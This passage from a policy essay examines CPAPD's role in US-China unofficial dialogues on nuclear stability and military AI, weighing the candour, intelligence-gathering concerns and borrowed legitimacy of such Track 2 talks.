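Specialists meeting in a small group without cameras are more likely to speak frankly, especially if they have met before. CPAPD has hosted talks of this kind, but almost everything known about their content comes from its own notices.

In October 2020, two weeks before the American presidential election, CPAPD hosted an online dialogue with scholars from Brookings and other American institutions, the third in a series on US-China relations. According to its notice in *International Exchanges*, the participants discussed China's place in the campaign and the likely China policy of the next administration. The Americans could provide most of the information on those subjects, with the Chinese participants mostly asking questions. CPAPD described the discussion as "honest and candid" in the notice but did not report any of the opinions expressed. No American participant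 seems to have published an account to compare with it.

CPAPD shared control of the next dialogue, on 10 December 2020, with the US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, and the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. The two American partners presumably had a say in the guest list, which makes the meeting more independent than a Wanshou conference. The Chinese side included scholars from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's research institute. They discussed strategic stability, the condition in which neither nuclear power has an incentive to strike first.

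CPAPD's notice on the December meeting has more substance, but it attributes every view to "scholars" without separating Americans from Chinese. These scholars want the two countries to avoid an arms race, build trust and talk more. The notice does not mention the number of China's warheads or American missile defences, which specialists from the two countries would almost certainly have argued over. In its paper on nuclear disarmament, CPAPD (2026) urged all parties to "seek common ground while reserving differences", but its notices describe only the common ground.

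Pugwash offers a better test of independence because it has its own network and a reputation to protect. It convened the 2006 workshop, with CPAPD as co-sponsor. Pugwash also lists Beijing workshops in 2004 and 2009 but does not name CPAPD for either, so CPAPD's part in them is uncertain.

The relationship has continued. Pugwash's secretary general, Karen Hallberg, went to Beijing and Chongqing in September 2025 at CPAPD's invitation for a conference on the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War. Peng complained there that some countries put military means first in settling disputes, as Zhou (2025) reported in *Beijing forum calls for global peace efforts*. Hallberg also met Peng and three of CPAPD's staff to discuss working together and keeping channels open, according to Pugwash's *Secretary General events in China, Russia, and US*. Few foreign scientists could arrange a private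 meeting with a senior member of China's legislature for themselves, but in return Hallberg attended a commemoration whose message the hosts had chosen.

### Access to which part of the party-state?

Few American organisers of nuclear talks expect a Chinese partner to be independent. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) draws mainly on a long series of such talks in which officials also took part. One Chinese partner was a think tank affiliated with the PLA, and the other was affiliated with the Foreign Ministry. A foreign organiser choosing a partner is therefore choosing which part of the party-state to talk to.

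That makes CPAPD's access look rather specialised. The International Department isn't responsible for missiles or arms control negotiations, but it does have some influence. Bandow (2013), in *Traversing Beijing*, wrote from a conference run directly by the department that it plays an important role in forming foreign policy. He noted that it had just hosted a North Korean delegation, and that Washington was greatly interested in the results. CPAPD could therefore be a good channel for discussing North Korea or how China sees foreign political parties, but a proposal on missile launch warnings should probably go to the PLA's think tank.

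The agendas differ as well. In October 2025 the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR) and the PLA-affiliated think tank held an off-the-record dialogue in Guizhou on Taiwan, the South China Sea, cybersecurity and relations between the two militaries. The American organisers wrote that the American participants had spoken "candidly". Like CPAPD, they were praising a dialogue they had helped to arrange, but they also listed the difficult subjects it covered.

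### CPAPD and military AI

CPAPD does not appear to have hosted a dialogue on military AI, though it has touched on the subject in larger meetings. The second Wanshou Dialogue included a session on new technology and global security, according to the SCO (2019), the Eurasian security organisation whose secretary-general attended. In 2025, speakers mentioned disruptive technologies and cyberattacks among many other topics.

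The closest CPAPD has come to a meeting on AI is its January 2026 visit to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The center's director, Da Wei, chaired the discussion, and CISS names no foreign participant. The visit looks more like CPAPD learning about AI from specialists than a dialogue between countries.

Other Chinese institutions host the international talks. The Tsinghua centre and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, held four rounds with European experts in 2024 and 2025. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the results. In July 2026 the Tsinghua centre held a seminar on managing the risks of military AI. CISS (2026) lists participants from the Academy of Military Sciences and from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, but not CPAPD. When UNIDIR's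 director visited Beijing in 2026, UNIDIR reported contacts with Tsinghua and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, among others. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a member of CPAPD, hosted a dinner during the visit.

### What participants say in defence of such talks

The fullest defence comes from two Americans in a different set of talks, on military AI, which met in Thailand in May 2024. They are Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked for anonymity. Both spoke to DefenseScoop for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, and neither mentioned CPAPD.

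The unnamed official assumed that someone at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the Americans. "That's okay," the official said, because the Americans wanted to pass on information, and a report through Chinese intelligence would get there faster. Shanahan understood the pessimists and said that he walked into every meeting "with my eyes wide open". The American team met Pentagon officials before the Thailand talks and planned to do so again afterwards. One participant claimed that AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the 2023 summit between Joe Biden and Xi without unofficial talks. The claim is hard to check, and the participant has a stake in it.

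They also explained how the talks got past official positions. The Chinese side preferred to discuss broad principles, so the group worked through a scenario in which one country's weapon killed the other's pilot because of an algorithmic error. Participants saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the military responsible had already done a great deal of safety work. The group then drafted guidelines for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. At one point a Chinese official suggested that 75 per cent safety would be enough, and put the toll at "one dead American". He may have been joking, but official readouts would not include such an ugly remark.

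The argument about intelligence applies quite well to CPAPD too. If the International Department gathers information from foreign guests, those guests can use their visits to send the party a message. Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* shows that such messages can arrive in some detail. Liu, a scholar at a Chinese state think tank, described to Chinese readers a nuclear dialogue that CPAPD also did not host. American scholars had previously said that the United States could accept being vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, but this time a well-known American scholar accepted retaliation with only a few warheads, not dozens or hundreds.

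The rest of the defence applies less well to CPAPD. The AI group worked in detail and kept out of the news until it had finished, and its members could brief the Pentagon. A Wanshou session brings together dozens of foreigners with little in common, and state media cover the opening. Clegg and Robertson do not mention briefing their governments. CPAPD's online talks of 2020 were more like the AI group's, but nothing in the notices suggests that they produced a draft or a set of guidelines.

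The defence also applies only to the American participants. They can disregard being overheard because the listener works for another country's government. A Chinese scholar may be overheard by an employer, or by someone who knows the employer. Accepting surveillance in exchange for access therefore does not make the Chinese participants more candid.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026), which held its own nuclear talks with a Shanghai academy in July 2025, offers another defense of unofficial talks. The US and China have no agreements on arms control or risk reduction, and a crisis could get out of hand. Unofficial talks are one way to reduce that danger. This is a good argument for having some talks, but it does not settle whether CPAPD should host them, since the American Academy found another Chinese partner.

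The complaint about selective readouts remains, but guests can largely deal with it by publishing their own accounts, as Robertson and Clegg did. This is harder after closed meetings, when a guest who has promised confidentiality must keep quiet while the host announces "substantial results". Agreeing on a joint text before anyone leaves would help.

Borrowed legitimacy is a harder problem, because even a guest who tells the truth can lend it to the hosts. In 2019 Chinese state television broadcast Bandow saying that China had "played an important role" in bringing North Korea to negotiate. CGTN's *Wanshou Dialogue on Global Security* presented this as a point few people disputed. Bandow presumably meant it, and plenty of American specialists would have agreed. But viewers heard it from a former Reagan aide at a conference in Beijing, which has some value for the hosts whatever he told them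 in private.

CPAPD is also not always selective about which foreign groups it meets. In 2025 its delegation to Stockholm attended a meeting arranged by the Schiller Institute, according to Nordquist's article in China Daily. The institute belongs to the political movement of Lyndon LaRouche, an American conspiracy theorist. A Brookings scholar who joins CPAPD's dialogues may not mind the association, but should know that CPAPD can present both the scholar and the institute as foreign friends of peace.
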